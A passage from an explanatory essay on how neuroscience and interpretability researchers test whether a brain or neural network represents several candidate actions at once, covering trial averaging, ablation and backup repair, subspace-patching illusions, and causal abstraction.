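Averaging matters in a dispute neuroscientists have had for years about what a monkey does when it sees two targets and doesn't yet know which one to reach for. It might prepare both movements, or it might prepare one and switch if necessary. The dispute is about activity in the dorsal premotor cortex, a brain area that is active while an animal prepares to move. Many neurons there fire most before reaches in a preferred direction.

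In 2005, Cisek and Kalaska reported that neurons for both targets were active during the wait, which suggested two simultaneous plans. Studies of this kind recorded from single electrodes and averaged over many trials to reduce noise. The idea of simultaneous plans became widely accepted. As late as 2016, *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, by Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues, described the area as appearing to represent all possible actions at once.

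Cisek and Kalaska included a control for guessing, which could produce the same averages. On trials with one target on the left and one on the right, a neuron that is most active for rightward reaches should be highly active on about half the trials if the monkey plans for one target at random, but active on nearly all of them if it plans for both. They checked which prediction was closer to the data.

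*Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* (Dekleva, Kording and Miller, 2018) showed that this control fails if the monkey has a favourite target. In one session, about 88% of the activity before the cue indicated a plan to reach right. Neurons that prefer the right would then be active on most trials, as if the monkey had planned both reaches. Neurons that prefer the left would be quiet, but the control probably excludes many of them because it keeps only neurons whose activity on two-target trials fits their preferred direction. The control wrongly indicated two plans in a simulation where the monkey always made a single, biased plan.

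They avoided averaging by recording from more than a hundred neurons at once in each of two monkeys. They reduced the activity at each moment to ten numbers and measured how close it came to the typical activity for each reach in trials with only one target. From this they calculated an index between 0 (one plan) and 1 (two plans). They also simulated two-plan activity to make sure the index could detect it.

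| Share of activity with an index above 0.2 | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials with one target | 3% | 1% |
| Simulated trials with two plans | 84% | 87% |
| Real trials with two targets | 6% | 3% |

The real two-target trials looked almost exactly like one-target trials. When the monkeys could choose freely, the decoded plan also tended to match the target they then chose, so the method was probably reading real plans.

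This is strong evidence that these monkeys planned one reach at a time in this task, but it doesn't settle whether Cisek and Kalaska's monkeys did the same. Dekleva and colleagues note that their task required no memorisation and put little time pressure on the animals, which may have encouraged a simple strategy. They also say that two simultaneous plans might develop after long training.

### Alternation in the hippocampus

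An average over time can hide the fact that a brain is alternating between two options rather than representing both at once. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded hippocampal neurons that fire at particular places as rats ran through a maze with several paths. The activity represented one upcoming path and then the other, switching about every 125 milliseconds. Over one second, each path would take up about four of the eight cycles, so a one-second average would show both at half strength.

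The rat's brain represents both paths on a single run, unlike the brain of a monkey that plans only one reach per trial. Both paths could therefore be candidates, even though the rat's brain alternates between them.

But regular alternation doesn't show that the rat is choosing. In *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession*, a simulated network alternated between the two arms of a T-shaped maze even though it had no goal and didn't compare the arms. Neurons that had just been active responded less for a while, which let activity spread into the other arm. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that the brain samples the space around an animal in a way that doesn't depend on past experience of the paths. If so, the two arms of a maze might appear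 in turn only because one is on the left and the other is on the right.

### Decoding one run at a time

Repeating the same input to an artificial network produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, so a "run" has to mean one pass through the network for one particular input, rather than a repeated trial as it does with a monkey. Averages can mislead when they combine different inputs, layers, token positions or, in the Sokoban agent, ticks.

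Dekleva and colleagues' method would also work well on path-finding networks. A researcher could first train a readout on graphs with only one correct path, so that no alternative interferes with the training. Given the activations and the labels of any proposed path, the readout would return a score for how strongly the network represents that path. The researcher would then set a threshold that only 3% of broken paths exceed.

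The next step is to apply the readout to graphs with two correct paths, before the network writes anything. If the network represents one path at a time, both scores should pass the threshold in only about 3% of graphs. If it represents both paths at once, both scores should usually pass. Each path needs its own score, because a probe that returns a single answer, like those for Sokoban pushes, would hide the second path. Checking each layer separately would show whether the paths are present together or one after the other.

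A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the network might store a path differently when another path is also available. Mixing the activations from two single-path graphs would at least show whether the readout can detect two paths when both are present in the form it learned, as the simulated trials did for the monkeys. A positive result would show that one run contains information about both paths, but the network might hardly use it, just as some language models hardly use the rhyme information at the newline.

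The same approach could test the carrot couplet, where "rabbit" and "habit" were both active on one newline. A good decoy would be "cohabit", which has the right sound but makes little sense in the poem. If all three words were about equally active, the newline would probably represent only the rhyme sound. If "rabbit" and "habit" were both clearly more active there than "cohabit", and the pattern held across many poems with similar decoys, that would be strong evidence that the model represents particular words as possible endings.

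## Intervening on an alternative to show that it was represented

Even clearly detecting "habit" in the activations at the newline wouldn't show that the model could use it in place of "rabbit". To find out whether a network depends on an alternative, a researcher has to change the activations and see what the network does next. The obvious experiment is to suppress the option the network chose, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit". But the network can then produce a replacement that it had not represented before the intervention.

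### Two networks with the same fallback

Two hypothetical networks have fifteen layers each. By layer 5, Network 1 holds three candidates, A, B and C, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. In layer 12, it picks the one with the highest score. Network 2 has found only A by layer 5. In layer 9, it checks whether A is still available. Layers 10 and 11 work out B from the description of the current situation only if A is blocked.

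Suppose two networks both output A, but one has also stored B, while the other works out B only after A is suppressed. If a researcher suppresses A at layer 8 by setting its strength to zero, both networks output B, so this experiment doesn't distinguish them. Erasing B alone doesn't distinguish them either, because both still output A.

Philosophers call the arrangement in Network 2 preemption. Either of two causes would be enough to produce an effect, but one acts and prevents the other from acting. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that researchers who ablate (switch off) a network's parts one at a time will miss the second cause, which they can detect only if the first is already ablated.

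To tell the two networks apart, the researcher erases B at layer 6 and then suppresses A at layer 8. Network 1 has lost its two best candidates, so it outputs C. Network 2 has no representation of B at layer 6, so the erasure has no effect. When layer 9 detects that A is suppressed, layers 10 and 11 compute B as usual, and the network outputs B.

If the researcher erases B as late as layer 11, Network 2 has already computed it, and B disappears from both networks. The researcher also has to suppress A before layer 9, or Network 2 will not respond to A's absence. In a real network nobody knows these layer numbers in advance, so a researcher would have to try many pairs of layers.

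Seeing the network output C is better evidence than only seeing that it doesn't output B. An intervention that damages the network could produce almost any output, whereas the hypothesis predicts C specifically. A useful control is to erase a decoy of similar strength, instead of B, at layer 6. Both networks should then output B when A is suppressed.

If Network 1 outputs C, its fallback depended on a stored B. This doesn't show that the network compares scores, because a network that stored A, B and C in order of preference, without scores, would also output C. If a network still outputs B, B may have been present at layer 6 without the later layers using it.

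### Finding B and removing nothing else

The test works only if the researcher can locate B. If B is stored in two places and the researcher erases one, Network 1 will still output B and look like Network 2. This is a risk in the chess experiments, which Cruz acknowledges may miss effects that are spread over several parts of Leela.

Removing too much causes the opposite error, because Network 2 needs the description of the situation to work out B. Suppose B is a rook move and erasing it also removes the information that there is a rook on d4. Layers 10 and 11 then can't compute B, so Network 2 chooses another move and looks like Network 1. One check is to apply the same erasure in positions where a different move by that rook is best. If the network still chooses those moves, the erasure probably left the information about the rook's position intact.

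Activation patching is a risky way to erase a candidate because it replaces one activation with another instead of just removing it. When Cruz patched Leela's last layer, squares outside the puzzle's line of play often had a noticeable effect. The square responsible was usually the target of the move Leela would have chosen on the corrupted board. A patch meant to erase B could therefore insert another candidate, C. To avoid this, the researcher should choose a corrupted board on which C is no better than on the original board.

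### When later layers repair the damage

The test also assumes that no later layer restores B, which is doubtful because language models often compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much every other layer added to the score of the model's top word.

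In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top word's score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score.

A repair of that size would defeat the test. If later layers restored 70% of B's score in Network 1, B would return at

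0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49,

which still beats C at 0.4. The network would output B, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had not depended on a stored B. Any repair above 0.4/0.7 ≈ 57% would have this effect. The comparison is only a rough one, because McGrath and colleagues measured the scores of words at the output. They leave open whether later layers also rebuild the missing features.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help write "Mary", but ablating all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. The paper proves that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part to any method that measures each part separately in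 the intact network.

Their solution is to measure how much each part matters before and after removing the main heads, and to rank the parts by the increase. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. A researcher could use the same ranking to look for parts that restore B after its erasure, then block them. But the ranking can't replace the test itself, because in both of our networks B becomes important only once A is gone.

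Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while freezing the backups, keeping the ones they had found at their normal outputs. The preference for "Mary" then fell sharply. Freezing can also be used in another version of the test. The researcher suppresses A at layer 8 and holds layers 9 to 11 at their outputs from the normal run. Network 1 still outputs B, because B was already there. Network 2 can't, because layers 10 and 11 were idle in the normal run. This version doesn't require erasing B, so the network can't undermine the test by repairing B. The researcher has to leave layer 12 unfrozen, since that is where Network 1 chooses.

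Whether backups really switch on is disputed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the parts that seem to compensate, which they call counterweights, were already counteracting the ablated part in the normal run, so ablating it also removes their opposing effect, which looks like repair.

They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the judgment. Instead of simply switching these neurons off, the researchers set them to a series of values λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They found that the contribution of a later part r was roughly

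E(r) = own(r) + γ(r) × λ.

A backup that switches on should stay flat until λ falls far enough and then rise, while a counterweight should give a straight line with a negative γ. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the values in between fairly well. In the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

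The straight lines are good evidence against a single switch that every input triggers at the same point, but weaker evidence against switches in general, because they were fitted to averages over many prompts. If each prompt had its own threshold, the average could still look like a straight line.

The distinction matters because counterweights threaten the test less than backups do. Suppose a later layer cancels half of B's strength. After B is erased, that layer has nothing left to cancel, so B stays gone, whereas a backup would restore it.

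A researcher could also weaken A in small steps and read B's strength just before layer 12. In Network 1, B's strength should stay at 0.7 throughout. In Network 2, it should stay at 0 until layer 9 no longer detects A, and then jump. If it rises steadily, A was probably inhibiting B, as one push inhibits another in Sokoban.

### Raising, exchanging and transplanting candidates

Other interventions also give different results in the two networks.

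| Intervention | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | A |
| Suppress A | B | B |
| Erase B | A | A |
| Erase B, then suppress A | C | B |
| Double B's score | B | A |
| Exchange the scores of B and C, then suppress A | C | B |

Doubling B's score distinguishes the two networks because only Network 1 has a score for B. There, the score rises from 0.7 to 1.4 and beats A's, while doubling has no effect in Network 2. Adding a fixed amount of B would be a much worse test because it could create B in both networks.

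Multiplying also gives a numerical prediction. B should overtake A when its score is multiplied by more than 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29, and C should need a factor of more than 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. If the required factors matched the decoded scores across many inputs, this would be good evidence that the network compares those scores. If B became gradually more likely but the factors did not match, the researcher might only be pushing the output towards B directly.

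Exchanging two scores tests whether each value is bound to its candidate. After the exchange, B has 0.4 and C has 0.7, so Network 1 should output C once A is suppressed. Both candidates are still present and both scores are ordinary, so later layers probably have less to repair. If the output doesn't change, the network may not use those scores, or it may recompute them from the situation. If B and C have no values that can be exchanged separately from the moves, the network might have a separate scoring rule for each move instead of a shared comparison.

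Researchers can show whether a network evaluates a candidate action by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the situation. Suppose a chess network rejects a knight move to g6 because a pawn guards the square. The researcher saves the activation that seems to represent the move, together with its low score, and inserts it when the network processes a board without the pawn, where the move is good but the network does not normally consider it. Because the inserted score was low, if the network now plays the move, later layers must have evaluated it again on the new board.

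If the network does not play the inserted move, it may have relied on the old score, or the inserted activation may not have represented a candidate at all. It helps to repeat the experiment in the other direction, taking the move with a high score from a board where it is good and inserting it on one where the pawn guards g6. A network that plays it anyway is relying on the stored score. A network that does not play it in either direction is probably evaluating the move directly from the board. The inserted activation must not also encode "g6 is unguarded", or the experiment will change the network's description of the board along with the candidate.

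### The missing steps in chess and poetry

Cruz's experiment with two lines of play lacks the second half of the test. After removing B's continuation, a researcher would need to suppress A's first move at a later layer and see whether Leela plays B or a third move. The corrupted board would also have to spoil only B, but Cruz chose boards that make both first moves unlikely.

Leela may have few layers left for this, because the head that links the third move to the first is in layer 12. If the researcher suppresses A after that layer, a network that computes its fallback only when needed has just two layers to do so. It might then fail to produce B even though it had never stored B, which would look like the result for Network 1.

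The carrot couplet experiment has the opposite gap. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's chosen ending, "rabbit", without first erasing "habit". When they suppressed both words, they also added "green", so the result can't show which ending the model would have chosen without that addition.

The proper test would erase "habit" on the newline at one layer and suppress "rabbit" there at a later one. If the model then ended the line with a word other than "habit", that would suggest it had relied on the stored word. If it still wrote "habit", the result would be hard to interpret, because every later token can attend to "grab it" and work out the rhyme again. Blocking that attention would prevent this, but it would also remove the sound the model needs to rhyme. In this case, it may be impossible to stop the model from rebuilding the candidate without also removing state information.

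### Directions that create what they seem to find

All of these tests need a direction for B. Researchers often find one with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. Patching along a direction changes only that part of the activation and leaves the rest alone. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h and h′ are the activations on the original and the other input, the patched activation is

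h + ((h′ − h) · v) v.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show that such a patch can work even if the network never uses that direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

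Suppose that x is 1 and a researcher wants to patch in 5. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, gives

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. The difference in the first unit has leaked into the second, which is normally silent. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that v carries the number.

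The same thing happened in GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to record which name came first. Patching along it lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP activation raised the preference by 8%, so the layer as a whole did not carry the signal in that way. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect shrank to 13.5%. After a similar correction, the effect of a direction they trained in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

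Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation can reveal such cases more generally. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if an activation is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit network, the third unit and the direction v each have an effect of +4, and the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has an effect of −4. The total is 4, which is the change from 1 to 5. The effects of v and the remaining direction normally cancel, but patching v alone leaves its effect uncancelled.

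They found that DAS often selects parts of an activation that have larger effects than the whole activation, because the usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In one small language model judging movie reviews, intervening along a trained direction in the final activation moved the output 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire activation. Training DAS to match the network's own effect removed most of the excess. However, comparing effect sizes can't detect every illusion. In the three-unit network, v has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so its effect doesn't look too large.

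In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that such effects can still be meaningful, as evidence of causal structure latent in the network (as reported by Tanyel and Ayvaz). This argument has some merit, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between dormant and genuine directions is artificial in the three-unit example, where rotating the coordinates can exchange their roles. They think this is harder in a real model, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

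The reply doesn't help much with candidates, though, because the question is whether the network represented B on this run, not whether an intervention could make it produce B. Network 2 has latent structure for B in layers 10 and 11. A direction trained to make it output B might succeed by activating those layers, and the researcher would mistake Network 2 for Network 1. It is safer to find the direction without using the intervention's effect, for instance by averaging activations from inputs where B is the only good option.

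### Maps that fit any algorithm

To say that a real network works like Network 1 is to claim that it implements a whole algorithm, which computes three scores and picks the highest. Causal abstraction is a theory of what makes such claims true. A network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on either has matching effects. If changing B's score in the algorithm changes the choice to B, then changing the corresponding part of the activations should also change the network's output to B. Researchers measure how often the two agree and call this rate interchange-intervention accuracy.

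The theory doesn't restrict the map to directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task can be matched to every network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
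- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can recover the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and return an activation that makes the remaining layers produce that output. The map then implements the algorithm instead of the network. Networks 1 and 2 give the same normal output, so under these assumptions a researcher could match a single real network to both.

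Maps like this can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues studied language models with 31 to 410 million parameters completing sentences with the right name. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached near-perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps did not, and in the largest model their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

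Requiring the map to be linear therefore restores some content to the claim, but it might exclude real candidates that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, but reports no known case of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. So the restriction is reasonable for now, though it has less support for agents like the one that plays Sokoban.

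Using a linear map is not enough, however. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. The directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz found to have exaggerated effects were also all linear.

A stronger test is to try the map on new cases. A nonlinear map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. For chess, a researcher could fit the map on some moves and positions and test it on others, including pairs of candidates that never occurred together in training. The map should still work if it has found a general format for candidates, but not if it merely looks up inputs.

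The researcher should also fix the map before the decisive experiment. If the map is trained on runs in which B is erased and A suppressed, with C as the correct answer, agreement shows only that the training succeeded. A map fitted on ordinary positions can be tested by whether it predicts C in that experiment, because the network might output something else. The researcher should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and to the algorithm of Network 2. If either fits equally well, the result is no evidence that the network represented B in advance.
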